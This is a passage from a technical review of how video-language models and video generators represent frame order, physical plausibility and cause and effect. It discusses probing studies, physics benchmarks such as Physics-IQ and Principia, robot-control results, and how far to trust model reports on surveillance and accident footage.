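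Kim and colleagues found this pattern in SigLIP, an image encoder that processes each frame separately. A probe with access to the positions of SigLIP's tokens identified the direction 65.3% of the time. This makes the two faults harder to tell apart, because the language model receives the evidence but still has to compare the frames itself.

The connector can lose a lot of the evidence. Han and colleagues joined InternVideo2, an encoder that computes across frames, to a language model through several connectors, and trained each combination to recognise direction. With 256 visual tokens, a connector that kept all 16 time steps reached 92.0%, and one that reduced them to four reached 78.8%. A Q-Former, which condenses a video into a fixed number of tokens, stayed close to chance. Training the encoder to match videos with captions caused a similar loss, with the probe's score on InternVideo2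 falling from 81.1% to 49.5%.

### Plausibility in the encoder and in the answer

Ballout, Jassim and Bruni (2025), in *Pixels to Principles*, looked for the same kind of loss in judgements about physics. They asked nine open models whether the events in videos from the GRASP and IntPhys 2 benchmarks were plausible. No model averaged more than 54% on either benchmark, where chance is 50%.

Classifiers trained on the vision encoders' output did much better on GRASP, scoring 85.0% for InternVL2.5-78B, 80.2% for the smallest LLaVA-OneVision model and 70.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. These classifiers were small neural networks with one hidden layer, so they could find patterns that a linear probe would miss. In all nine models, they scored higher on the encoder's output than on the language model's last layer, even when the prompt explained that a dropped ball should reach the floor. Ballout and colleagues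 conclude that the language model fails to use what the encoder provides.

The gap between 85% and 54% probably overstates how much information the language model failed to use. The researchers averaged each video's features over space and time before training the classifiers, which removes most information about the order of events. Some violations in GRASP, such as a ball hanging in mid-air, are visible without knowing that order. The classifiers also trained on other videos of the same 16 scenes, so they could learn what the wrong outcome looks like in each scene without learning physics in general. The language models had no such training. Even so, InternVL2.5-78B scored 97.7% on a scene about support when it described the video before answering.

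On IntPhys 2, the classifiers scored at chance on both the encoders and the language models. This looks more like an encoding failure, although averaging over time could also have hidden a brief violation. The same model may therefore need different repairs for different kinds of events.

### Position labels against pixels

The language model also receives a position label with each visual token, a number that its attention mechanism uses to place the token in the sequence. The labels normally match the order of the frames, so a correct answer does not show whether the model relied on the labels or on the frame order.

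*What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* reverses a video's frames but leaves each frame's original label attached, so the frames appear in reverse order while the labels still give the original order. For comparison, the models also receive an ordinary reversed video, in which the labels match the new order. The table shows the percentage of answers that name the reversed or the forward event in questions about direction of movement. Chance is 25%.

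| Model | Ordinary reversed video: reversed event | Labels in conflict: reversed event | Labels in conflict: forward event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 63 | 61 | 6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 79 | 65 | 5 |
| Molmo2-4B | 65 | 5 | 62 |
| Molmo2-8B | 60 | 8 | 67 |

Changing only the labels reversed most answers from Molmo2, an open model by the American institute Ai2. This intervention shows that Molmo2 uses the labels, which a probe could not have shown. Qwen3-VL's answers mostly followed the frames. Standard checks would not have revealed this difference, because both models score about 20 points higher when they see the whole video instead of one frame.

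Molmo2 usually described the ordinary reversed clips correctly and still needed the pictures to identify what happened at each position, so following the labels is different from pattern completion. Part of the contrast between Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL may come from how they process tokens. In Qwen3-VL, each visual token can use information only from earlier ones, so the sequence itself provides a cue to order. Molmo2 lets visual tokens use information from one another in both directions. Meta's PerceptionLM has the same kind of labels as Molmo2 and the one-way processing of Qwen3-VL, and its results fell between theirs, so neither feature alone explains the difference.

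The study shuffled videos and patched in activations from the ordered versions. Shuffling lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the TempCompass benchmark from 73.8% to 57.0%. Patching throughout the first half of the layers raised it to 73.2%, which is unsurprising because this effectively puts the frames back in order. Patching only in the second half still raised it to 69.5%, so the later layers do use visual activations that depend on frame order.

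Errors caused by wrong labels were harder to repair. With the frames in the right order but the labels reversed, the same model scored 67.5%, and inserting correct activations just before layer 3 raised this by only about half a point. In Qwen3-VL-4B, a linear probe identified a frame's place in the sequence 27% of the time at layer 3 and 84% by layer 20, but reversed labels prevented this rise. The model apparently works out the order in its middle layers, where the labels apply again at every step, which may be why correcting the earlier activations helped so little.

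Patching cannot show whether a model follows the labels or the frames, because the labels enter each layer separately and are not part of the activations that patching replaces. The evidence for the contrast between Molmo2 and Qwen3-VL therefore comes from the label swap.

In Qwen3-VL, the order of frames became easier to read in the middle layers, whereas in Qwen2.5-VL the direction of playback became harder to read there. Both findings could hold for a single model, because a model can represent which frame came third without representing whether the event naturally runs that way.

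### Video generators and image encoders

Esmati and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of the small Wan video generator. A generator normally starts from noise, so to get activations for an existing video, they ran the denoising process backward, from the video toward noise. The probes, which judged each clip by itself, averaged about 81% on IntPhys and InfLevel, compared with 71.4% for probes of a V-JEPA 2 encoder.

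The same probes scored 50% on the compressed video that enters the generator. The compressed video must contain the information, because the generator computes its activations from it. The generator's layers turned the information into a form that a linear probe could extract, so a low probe score does not show that the information is missing.

The ten-point lead does not show that Wan has learned more physics than V-JEPA 2, because a probe of V-JEPA 2's encoder leaves out the model's predictions. V-JEPA 2's surprise score, which uses those predictions, was 87% on IntPhys, but that test used pairs of clips, which are easier to judge than single clips.

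Two other papers offer evidence on whether generators can use such information. *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise* (2026) found that a probe could read plausibility from a generator's middle layers even among videos from a single source, so the probe was not just recognising which generator had made a clip. The paper then used this signal to steer generation toward more plausible videos. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) trained probes to read physical quantities whose true values came from a simulator. For some of these probes, shifting a generator's activations along the directions they had found changed the resulting video. This is stronger evidence than a probe score because it shows that those directions can affect the output.

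Information about plausibility can exist in a model that has never processed a video. Internò, Pondaven and colleagues (2026), in *GEOPHYS*, used four image encoders trained without video or physics. They passed each frame through an encoder and followed how its features changed. If z_t is the list of features for frame t, the step to the next frame is v_t = z_{t+1} − z_t, and the angle between two successive steps is

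θ_t = arccos[ (v_t · v_{t+1}) / (‖v_t‖ ‖v_{t+1}‖) ].

The features tend to change smoothly when an object moves smoothly, and abruptly when it vanishes or jumps. For one encoder, the variation in this angle identified the impossible video in 80.8% of LikePhys pairs, compared with 62.4% for a linear probe on the same encoder's features.

On IntPhys 2, single encoders scored between 58.8% and 61.7%, but a combination of all four reached 93.3%, close to the human score of 96.4%. This jump is hard to explain, so the single-encoder scores are safer to rely on. If the encoders' errors were independent, a majority vote would be right about 66% of the time, and at least one encoder would be right in about 98% of pairs. The combination follows whichever encoder gives the strongest signal, so to reach 93.3%, that encoder would almost always have to be a correct one.

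Internò and colleagues describe their measure as a correlate of plausibility and do not claim that the encoders represent physics. The measure gives a video the same score forward and backward, so it could not detect a shattered vase reassembling itself. A probe that separates possible from impossible clips may likewise depend on smoothness and need no representation of solidity or gravity.

### Changing the encoder and the training data

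Kim and colleagues tested how well playback speed could be judged at successive stages of a model. Each video showed the same clip twice, one copy above the other, and the task was to judge whether one copy ran faster, slower or at the same speed. A linear probe scored 86.7% on features from the V-JEPA encoder and 83.5% after the connector. The complete model, trained on captions and ordinary questions, scored 33.7%, close to the 33.3% expected by chance. It gave the same answer to a clip and its re-timed copy 89% of the time.

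Their repair, V-JEPA-LM, adds training questions about altered clips. Some simple algebra shows why this could help. Let c be the average of the activations for a clip and its altered copy, and let d be half the difference between them. The activations are then c + d for the clip and c − d for the copy. If the model chooses its answer from a weighted sum of these activations, with weights g, the two scores are

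clip: g · c + g · d

copy: g · c − g · d.

Suppose a positive score means "faster", and the right answers are "faster" for the clip and "slower" for the copy. If g · c is 3 and g · d is 0.5, the scores are 3.5 and 2.5, and the model answers "faster" both times because the shared content of the scene outweighs the difference in speed. Training that requires opposite answers pushes g · c toward zero. If it reaches zero, the scores become 0.5 and −0.5, and both answers are right.

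Software generated these questions by altering existing clips in 14 ways, such as reversing, mirroring or re-timing them. They made up about 6% of the training examples and raised the model's accuracy on the speed questions from 33.7% to 92.8%. A model with the weaker SigLIP encoder, trained on the same data for the same number of steps, scored only 34.8%. The large gain therefore depended on both the added questions and the stronger encoder, at least at that stage of training.

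Kim and colleagues tested whether the finished model used the information about speed by removing eight directions associated with speed from its visual tokens. Accuracy on unfamiliar combinations of speeds fell from 98.9% to 65.7%, whereas removing random directions that carried as much of the signal lowered it only to 97.2%. On a second set, with unfamiliar speed ratios, removing the speed directions lowered accuracy by only about seven points, so the model must also have had other ways to judge speed.

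The repair helped on paired tests too. On Minimal Video Pairs, the four-billion-parameter version of V-JEPA-LM got 58.1% of pairs right, compared with 46.2% for the best other open model of its size, though it still scored far below people. It answered correctly about both the original and the reversed version of a natural clip 47.7% of the time, compared with at most 35.4% for other open models of its size.

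Training on playback direction alone did not bring the same benefit. In a smaller version of the model, training on the full set of altered clips raised the average over 12 benchmark scores from 61.5% to 66.0%. When the model was trained on questions about playback direction instead, the average was 61.2%, although it learned to answer those questions with 95.9% accuracy on unseen clips.

### From readable information to causes

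Speed, order and plausibility are properties of the clip itself, but answering a question about causes requires working out what an intervention would change. A model that can tell which of two copies of a clip runs faster may still be unable to work out how a faster ball would affect the next ball it hits.

Steering a generator's activations could help to test this. When one ball hits another of equal mass in an ideal collision, the second ball should leave at the first ball's speed. Researchers could look for the direction in the activations that corresponds to the first ball's speed, raise that speed by 50% before the collision, and measure the second ball's speed in the resulting video. If the second ball also leaves 50% faster, the generator connects the two speeds as the law requires, at least in that kind of scene. If only the first ball speeds up, the direction encodes that ball's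 motion, but the generator does not use it to determine the second ball's motion.

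## Generated futures and the claim that video models are world models

Companies that build video generation models often present them as models of the world, not just tools for making footage. The best-known example is OpenAI's February 2024 report on its generator Sora, *Video generation models as world simulators*, which described larger video models as a promising path towards "general purpose simulators of the physical world". In 2026, Black Forest Labs argued in *FLUX 3* that a model trained on images, video and sound must learn "a representation of the world", including how objects hold together and move. NVIDIA that year called its Cosmos 3 models "omnimodal world models" and offered them as a basis for robots and other agents that act in physical space.

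*Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2026) sets out arguments for and against the claim that video models are world models. In favour, a model that has to predict how a video continues will do better if it has learned that objects fall and that juice changes the colour of water. Language models learned a great deal of structure from an equally simple task, predicting the next piece of text. Against the claim, a video model is trained only on footage and cannot push an object to see what happens, as a child does with toys, so it may be unable to tell a cause from something that happens at the same time. It could also produce realistic footage by reproducing common patterns from its training data.

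A model can get some evidence about cause and effect from watching videos, because they often show people pushing, dropping and pouring things and what happens next. But it cannot choose an experiment that would decide between two explanations.

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when the company developed V-JEPA, shares the goal but argues that a model should predict abstract features instead of pixels, because most of the detail in a video, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree, is unpredictable and irrelevant. The surprise tests gave his view only mixed support, since Cosmos-4B nearly matched V-JEPA 2 on the first IntPhys.

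### Three readings of "world model"

The claim that video models are world models can be read in three ways, some stricter than others. The Physics-IQ benchmark by Motamed and colleagues includes a filmed experiment that illustrates them, in which someone drops either a kettlebell or a piece of paper onto a pillow.

- **Rendering:** the model produces a video of a falling kettlebell that looks plausible.
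- **Prediction:** given the start of the real recording, the model shows the pillow giving way where, when and as much as it really did.
- **Intervention:** if paper replaces the kettlebell, the model leaves the pillow almost flat and keeps the rest of the scene the same.

Only the intervention reading matches the full definition of a world model, and a model can predict well without meeting that definition. Suppose all the heavy objects in the training videos were dark and all the lightweight ones were pale. A model could then use an object's colour to predict the dent it would leave in a pillow. Its predictions would be right for objects that fit this pattern, but it would underestimate the dent left by a kettlebell painted white.

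### Physics-IQ

For Physics-IQ, a test of prediction, Motamed and colleagues filmed 66 scenarios twice each from three fixed camera positions, producing 396 eight-second videos. According to Internò and colleagues, 38 of the scenarios involve solid objects, 15 fluids, eight optics, three heat and two magnetism. In one scenario, a rubber duck in the middle of a row of dominoes interrupts the chain, whereas a model that fills in the usual scene would show the whole row falling.

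The model receives the first three seconds of a video, or the last frame of those three seconds if it accepts only a picture. Most models also receive a description that does not reveal the outcome. The model then generates the next five seconds.

Because the camera never moves, software can detect movement by marking the pixels that change between frames. Three of the four measures compare the marked areas in the generated and real videos, using intersection over union:

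IoU = area with movement in both videos / area with movement in at least one.

If 100 pixels change in the real video and 80 in the generated one, and 60 change in both, the IoU is 60/120 = 0.5. The spatial version compares where movement occurred, regardless of when. The spatiotemporal version compares the videos frame by frame, so timing matters too. The weighted version also measures how much movement occurred in each place, which distinguishes a swinging pendulum from a ball that rolls past once. The fourth measure, mean squared error (MSE), compares pixel values directly.

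Even two real takes of the same experiment differ, because of small changes in friction or release. Their spatial IoU averaged only 0.678. The score therefore divides each of the model's three IoU values by the value for the two real takes, averages the results and subtracts the model's excess MSE. For Runway Gen 3, this gives roughly

(0.201/0.678 + 0.115/0.535 + 0.116/0.577) / 3 − (0.015 − 0.002) = 0.22,

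close to its published score of 22.8%. A score of 100% means that the generated video is as close to the first take as the second take was.

The table gives the first scores, in per cent. The last column shows how often Gemini 1.5 Pro picked out the generated video when paired with the real one. Chance is 50%, and lower figures mean more realistic videos.

| Model | Input | Physics-IQ score | Generated video identified |
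|---|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet | Several frames | 29.5 | 77.3 |
| Lumiere | Several frames | 23.0 | 86.9 |
| Runway Gen 3 | One image | 22.8 | 74.8 |
| VideoPoet | One image | 20.3 | 85.4 |
| Lumiere | One image | 19.0 | 79.8 |
| Stable Video Diffusion | One image | 14.8 | 81.3 |
| Pika 1.0 | One image | 13.0 | 80.5 |
| Sora | One image | 10.0 | 55.6 |

Sora's videos were the most realistic but scored lowest for physics. Motamed and colleagues point out that Sora often inserted cuts despite being told to keep the camera still, and each cut counts as movement in the wrong place. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well Sora models physics.

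Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and the Physics-IQ score (r = −0.46, p = 0.25). With only eight entries, the test could easily have missed a real relationship. Without Sora, the correlation is about +0.2. The individual videos are better evidence that a generated video can look convincing and be wrong. For a scene in which a burning match is lowered into water, Runway Gen 3 produced a photorealistic sequence in which a candle appeared and lit up. In an early trial, Lumiere turned a red pool table green, the usual colour, at the start of the footage it generated.

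People's judgements broadly support the ranking. On 25 of the scenarios, they almost always found the real video more physically plausible than the generated one. In three of four comparisons between models, they preferred the model with the higher Physics-IQ score. The exception was a pair with nearly equal scores.

### Later scores and a corrected test

Scores on the leaderboard of Google DeepMind's *Physics-IQ* rose quickly. Given several frames, the generator Magi-1 reached 56.0% in April 2025, and an October 2025 entry reached 62.6% by using V-JEPA 2 to choose among several Magi-1 continuations. Given a single image, the same two methods scored 30.2% and 36.9%. This gap is at least partly due to missing information rather than poor physics, because a still image does not show how fast a ball is rolling. The gain from V-JEPA 2 also suggests that predicting features and generating pixels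 can complement each other, so resolving the dispute with LeCun need not mean choosing between them.

Models lost some of the missing points because of flaws in the benchmark. *Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, 2026) found that 69 of the 198 test videos had unclear descriptions and 59 had movement unrelated to the experiment. One text described a paintbrush on a rotating platform, but in the video the brush rotated and the platform stayed still, so no model could predict the outcome correctly from that text.

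Rädsch and colleagues also changed the formula. The original divides by an average over all experiments, which penalizes generated videos of experiments with variable outcomes. If two real takes overlap by only 0.3, a generated video that is just as close to the first take scores 0.3/0.678 = 0.44 on the spatial measure instead of 1. The new formula scores each video against its own second take and weights all four measures equally. After the corrections, about four of the 15 pairs among the six models changed places in the ranking (Kendall's tau of 0.46 between the old and new orders).

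Scores on the two versions are not comparable. On the corrected version, *StrucPhysVideo* (2026) reports 45.5% for its own model, the highest score among 17 models that start from an image and text. NVIDIA's Cosmos3-Super was second with 42.7%. The comparison is based on results from 16 September 2026. The StrucPhysVideo model has about 30 billion parameters. Its developers selected training clips that show complete physical interactions and wrote captions that describe the movement of objects separately from that of the camera.

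These results partly support the prediction reading. The best models predict some of what actually happens next, but their videos match the real outcome much less closely than two runs of the same experiment match each other. This standard is stricter than human performance, because people could not predict exactly which pixels will change either. People's physics is approximate and sometimes wrong. When McCloskey, Caramazza and Green (1980) asked students to draw the path of a ball leaving a curved tube, many drew a path that kept curving, although the ball would travel in a straight line. A model with a low Physics-IQ score may still represent some physics, but its use as a simulator is limited.

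### Principia and relations between outcomes

Physics-IQ can also penalise a model for an outcome that was possible but did not happen in the recording. *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by testing relations between two objects in the same video. Its 529 scenes cover eight phenomena, including free fall, friction, pendulums and springs.

In one experiment, two blocks of different mass slide down identical slopes. Gravity pulls a block of mass m along the slope with a force of mg sin θ, where g is the acceleration due to gravity and θ is the angle of the slope. Friction opposes it with a force of μmg cos θ, where μ measures the roughness of the surfaces. Dividing the difference by m gives the acceleration:

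a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ).

The mass cancels out, so the blocks must arrive together. A viewer can check this without knowing the frame rate or the size of the blocks. For two balls dropped from heights h₁ and h₂, the fall times t₁ and t₂ must satisfy h₁/h₂ = (t₁/t₂)².

For most phenomena, the score compares two quantities, F₁ and F₂, that should be equal:

S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|).

If one block takes 20 frames to arrive and the other takes 30, the score is 1 − 10/50 = 0.8. A model that made every ball fall for the same length of time would score 0.67 on a scene where one ball starts twice as high as the other. The scoring is lenient, yet none of the six generators exceeded 0.42 overall. If all the errors were the same size, a score of 0.42 would mean that one quantity was almost four times the other. The average may instead combine nearly correct scenes with complete failures.

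All six generators, including Google's Veo 3.1, scored about 0.8 on VBench, a standard measure of visual quality. Thozhiyoor and colleagues also found that larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones.

The researchers discarded generated videos that lacked the basic movement, such as a dropped object moving down, which favours the models. But they also used an image editor to remove the experimenter, strings and release mechanisms from the first frame. This may have made some of the pictures look unnatural, which would disadvantage the models.

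The generators clearly meet the standard for rendering but fall well short of the standard for prediction. Principia also comes close to testing interventions, because the two objects often differ in a single property, such as mass. But both objects are in the same video, so the model never has to show how one scene would change if that property were different.

Models that answer in words also had trouble with these relations. Thozhiyoor and colleagues used a simulator to make correct and incorrect versions of the experiments and asked four video-language models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, to detect the violations. The best model was right 67% of the time, and most were near chance.

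### Physical laws or similar cases

*How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) suggests how a generator could produce convincing movement without learning the law behind it. The researchers trained diffusion models from scratch on simulated videos of simple shapes moving and colliding, so they knew exactly what each model had seen. The models' predictions were almost perfect for speeds and sizes within the range of the training data but failed outside it, and neither larger models nor more data of the same kind solved the problem.

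A model trained only on fast balls tended to speed up a slow one. When all the training balls were red and all the squares were blue, a blue ball turned into a square. Kang and colleagues concluded that the models imitated the most similar training example, with colour counting most towards similarity, followed by size, speed and shape.

The models did better on new combinations of familiar objects. When the researchers increased the number of object combinations in training from 6 to 60, along with the amount of data, the share of generated videos that people judged abnormal fell from 67% to 10%. More varied data can therefore help even if a larger model alone does not. But the models still failed outside the training range, which is evidence against the view of Motamed and colleagues, who cite the study as a sign that models can acquire physical laws with enough data.

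These were small models trained on artificial scenes, so the results do not measure what current generators can do. Real video covers far more cases, and a model that imitates similar cases from its training could predict many everyday events correctly. It would be most likely to fail when a familiar scene contains an unusual detail, such as a duck among the dominoes.

### What-If World

Cai, Song and colleagues (2026) test interventions directly in *What-If World*. They took real frames from driving footage and robot-arm recordings, and wrote 319 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair describe the same scene but differ in one physical detail. The model generates one video for each prompt, starting from the same frame.

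In one pair, a grey van drives alongside the car with the camera. The car accelerates hard in one version and brakes hard in the other. Neither prompt mentions which vehicle ends up ahead, so the model has to work that out. The pairs cover six kinds of change:

| What changes | Example |
|---|---|
| Surface friction | Braking on dry asphalt or on ice |
| Material | Closing a gripper on a rigid block or a sponge |
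| Obstacles | A clear path or a misplaced cone |
| Alignment | Gripping an object squarely or slightly to one side |
| Force or degree | Braking gently or hard |
| Sequence | Closing the gripper before or after it reaches the object |

Gemini 3.1 Pro judged whether each video followed its prompt, obeyed physics and kept the scene stable. It then judged the two videos together, including whether their endings differed in the right way. Judging the pair would expose a model that produced almost the same convincing video for gentle and hard braking, even though each video would pass by itself.

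None of the nine models scored above 52% on the paired criteria, and the four open models scored about 28%. Most models did much better when Gemini judged their videos one at a time. The results therefore support the rendering reading much more than the intervention reading.

The score was 40.4% for changes in force and 14.2% for changes in friction. Cai and colleagues suggest that models respond to changes with obvious visual effects rather than being sensitive to physics in general. The design could also contribute to the difference, because both videos start from the same frame. The first picture cannot look icy in one version and dry in the other, so the model has to follow the text over the picture. The judge may also miss small differences between trajectories, as Gemini 3.1 Pro missed some obvious violations in PhyGround. Cai and colleagues checked the automatic judgements against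 human ones, but errors by the judge would still matter most for subtle changes.

Because the interventions are given in words, a model can also fail by misunderstanding the instruction. A model that treats "brake gently" and "brake hard" as the same request may still represent how a car slows down. But for someone who wants to use the model to compare possible actions, this failure is as serious as getting the physics wrong.

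### Chains of causes

In *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge with a simulator. They built 50 scenes in which one event sets off a series of others, and simulated each scene to get the correct outcome. Then they changed one object at a time, by deleting, moving or resizing it or changing its mass, and reran the simulation. This produced 2,832 altered scenes, of which they used 225 for the main intervention test.

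When something in a scene is changed, a good model should alter only the movement that the change affects. Suppose someone removes the third domino from a row while a ball rolls across the other side of the table. If the gap is wide enough, the first two dominoes should still fall, the later ones should stay upright, and the ball should roll as before. Li and colleagues therefore use two measures. "Effect" covers movement that should appear or disappear, and "preserve" covers movement that should stay the same. A model that ignores the missing domino can do well on "preserve" but not on "effect". Generated videos often vary from one run to the next, so a difference between two videos does not by itself show that the model responded to the change.

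Changes in mass are the hardest to get right from appearance alone, because only the description changes and the first frame, which stays the same, gives the model no visual cue to the change.

The nine open models responded only weakly and unselectively to the interventions, and they also had trouble with the unaltered scenes. The table shows results for five of the models when the prompt described the starting scene but not what would happen. Scores run from 0 to 1.

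| Model | Movement in the right place | Right place and time | Events and their causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wan2.2-A14B | 0.312 | 0.080 | 0.252 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 0.252 | 0.043 | 0.357 |
| Wan2.1-14B | 0.204 | 0.055 | 0.196 |
| LTX-Video-13B | 0.182 | 0.037 | 0.189 |
| HunyuanVideo | 0.178 | 0.027 | 0.174 |
| Average of all nine | 0.194 | 0.043 | 0.193 |

The measure of place and time is very strict. A generated ball that follows the correct path but stays one ball's width behind never overlaps the real ball, so it scores zero in every frame. Such delays may partly explain the low scores in that column. The last column is more informative because it is based on questions about which events occurred and what led to them. LTX-Video-13B, one of the two leaders on YoCausal's Reverse Surprise Index, was only average on these questions.

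Li and colleagues also tried more detailed prompts, which named the first event or described the whole chain of events. The models then showed more of the correct events, but the movement remained poor. When the prompt describes the whole chain, a model has less to predict, so its task is closer to rendering a story it has been given.

In most of the failures that the researchers examined, objects did not stay consistent or a necessary event did not happen, so the video never reached the point where it could test causality. This makes the intervention results harder to interpret. If a model cannot keep a row of dominoes intact, its video cannot show whether it has learned what happens when one is missing. The models do not meet the intervention standard in these scenes, but not necessarily because they have not learned cause and effect. Probes have found information about plausibility inside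 the small Wan generator, so a generator may contain information that its videos do not reflect.

### Requests for impossible events

Another way to test a generator is to ask for something that breaks the usual rules. *Do Joint Audio-Video Generation Models Understand Physics?* (Cui, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests seven models that produce both image and sound on 321 prompts, 53 of which describe impossible combinations. One describes a cat that opens its mouth and barks like a dog, with its lips in time with the sound.

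The scoring for ordinary prompts covers whether the image and sound match the description, follow physics and fit each other. For example, turning up a volume knob should make the music louder, and closing a ringing clock in a foam-lined box should muffle it. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 did best on physics, with an overall pass rate of 66.0%. The scores of the leading commercial models fell by 45% to 69% on the impossible prompts.

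How to interpret this drop depends on what the models produced instead. If the cat meowed, the model apparently followed its prior over the instruction. This would show that the model firmly associates cats with meowing, but not that it understands the rule, though someone who believes that video models understand the world could count it in their favour. A person who knows why cats meow can also imagine one that barks, and a physics simulator can run with gravity reversed. Similarly, a model that represents a rule separately from its usual examples should be able to change it on request.

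If the model produced a distorted cat or no bark, that would be weaker evidence about its priors, because it may have been unable to combine two things that rarely occur together in its training data.

Generators also break physical laws without being asked, as in TRAVL's clips. If a model does this but has trouble breaking the laws on request, the trouble comes from limited control over which regularities its videos follow, not from a strict knowledge of physics. That counts against the intervention reading, although it is compatible with good rendering and fairly good prediction of ordinary events.

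### GPT-6 Astra and robots

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from models that control robots. GPT-6 Astra can do this without generating a video of the future, but it must choose actions that will have the right effect. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested it on 12 benchmarks, most of them for handling objects and the others for navigation and household tasks. The model came close to the maximum score on several, and scored 81.9% on RoboDojo and 87.3% on DexJoCo, which tests skilled hand movements.

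These scores come from favourable conditions. Before most of the tests, GPT-6 Astra studied successful demonstrations and wrote notes, reference movements and computer programs to use during them. It also had up to ten times the usual number of steps. On RoboDojo, the extra steps roughly tripled its success rate, because it could notice a failed action and try again. Success after many attempts is weak evidence of prediction, since trial and error can succeed without it.

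A smaller comparison without these advantages is more informative. On four tasks from SIMPLE, a benchmark for humanoid robots, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 70.8% of the time with no demonstrations and the normal number of steps. Demonstrations raised this to 90.8%. A model could hardly reach 70.8% without some usable knowledge of how its actions affect objects, so this result gives the intervention reading some support. The result does not show how far ahead the model can predict, because the model can correct its course after each observation.

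Navigation gave a more modest result. In *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?*, Dai, Wu and Zhu (2026) had GPT-6 Astra follow written directions through simulated buildings, with no training for the task. It ended close enough to the goal to count as a success in 26 of 50 attempts, although in eight of those it ran out of steps without an accepted decision to stop. Given this single run, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 38% to 66%. The surrounding software also chose which earlier observations the model received and could block its actions, so the result reflects the whole system, not the model alone. In one attempt, the model correctly identified that it had not yet gone through a doorway, but the system kept turning on the spot.

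Developers are also adding actions to video generators, which partly answers the objection that such models only watch. A second version of StrucPhysVideo takes a picture and a series of commands for a robot's arms, and generates what the robot's camera would show. Black Forest Labs trained FLUX 3 to predict actions as well as video, and reports that video quality had fully recovered after 3,500 training steps. This shows that one model can do both tasks, but not that it uses what it learned from video to choose its actions.

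Real robots are a harder test of prediction than simulation because mistakes are harder to correct. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also covers eight robot configurations outside simulation. The model did well at picking objects up from a table and could move a camera to get a better view. It had more trouble with soft materials, precise contact and long tasks. Safety rules, mechanical limits and the need to act in time made it harder than in simulation to make up for mistakes with extra steps, and the model could not reliably recover from errors with lasting consequences.

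## Trusting AI reports of real events

People who ask a model about real footage often want to know whether something unusual happened, such as a driver failing to brake or a patient falling instead of sitting down. A model that fills in the usual scene will describe most recordings correctly but miss many of these events. Its average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how far to trust its reports.

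### Why average accuracy misleads

Suppose a model screens 10,000 clips, ten of which show something unusual. It catches 30% of the unusual events and raises a false alarm on 1% of the ordinary clips.

| | Unusual clips | Ordinary clips |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 3 | about 100 |
| No alarm | 7 | about 9,890 |

The model is right about 98.9% of the clips, but a model that never reports anything unusual would be right about 99.9% of them and be useless, because it would miss every unusual event.

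Only about 3% of the first model's alarms are correct, so someone has to check each one. The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence that a clip is ordinary, since it lowers the chance that the clip is unusual only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,400. Missed events are hard to find afterwards. Someone who watched 100 randomly chosen clips with no alarm would have about a 7% chance of finding one.

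These figures depend on how many of the clips are unusual. An insurer usually asks about a recording because somebody thinks something happened in it, so unusual clips are probably more common among those it checks. If half the clips are unusual, the same model is right only 64.5% of the time, and 41% of its "nothing unusual" answers are wrong.

### Surveillance footage

Yao, Danesh Pazho and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal LLMs Ready for Surveillance?*, found that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, had a strong tendency to report nothing abnormal in real footage. They cut recordings from two surveillance collections into clips of one to three seconds and asked the model whether each clip contained abnormal behaviour. With one prompt, it flagged only 4.5% of the abnormal three-second clips from the ShanghaiTech collection, though every clip it flagged was abnormal. When the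 researchers added a list of events to look for, it flagged 53.3% of the abnormal clips, and 81.2% of the clips it flagged were abnormal. On the other collection, CHAD, it never flagged more than 33.6% of the abnormal clips, even with a list.

Yao and colleagues conclude that the model could see the events but lacked the confidence to report them. The original question may also have been unclear. As they point out, running is normal in a park but suspicious in a restricted area, so without a list the model has to guess what counts as abnormal. The drop in the share of alarms that were correct suggests that the list also made the model more likely to raise an alarm.

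In everyday use, a far smaller share of alarms would be correct than in this test. If half the test clips were unusual, the result with the list would imply false alarms on about 12% of ordinary clips. At that rate, if only one clip in 1,000 were unusual, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be correct.

### Traffic accidents

A model can score well on questions about an accident without having followed the accident. *From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on multiple-choice questions about real accidents, with and without the video. The table shows the models' average accuracy in per cent.

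| Benchmark | Chance level | No video | 16 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| MM-AU | 20 | 53.3 | 48.6 |
| AccidentBench | 25 | 30.0 | 33.1 |
| SUTD-TrafficQA | 25 | 30.9 | 42.7 |
| VRU-Accident | 25 | 46.9 | 62.6 |

On MM-AU, the models did better without the video. The wording of the answer options explains much of this, since answers with one structure are correct 234 times in the dataset. InternVL2.5-8B became less accurate when it was given 64 frames instead of 8, and its accuracy fell again at 256.

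The video did help the models on the other three benchmarks. It could also help on MM-AU after Korkut and colleagues removed the questions most open to shortcuts, leaving 836 of 2,453. On those 836 questions, the video raised the accuracy of a model not used in the filtering by 7.4 points.

Only one of these traffic studies, *CrashSight* (Gan, Ma and colleagues, 2026), directly addresses time and cause. It tested eight models on real crashes recorded by roadside cameras. The models described the scenes well but had trouble with the timing and causes of events.

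### Events that last a second

The decisive part of an incident can be very short. *Moment-Video*, from June 2026, contains 1,000 questions whose answers depend on brief events, such as an object falling or a ball changing direction. Annotators timed the decisive events in 300 of the videos, and 87.7% lasted a second or less.

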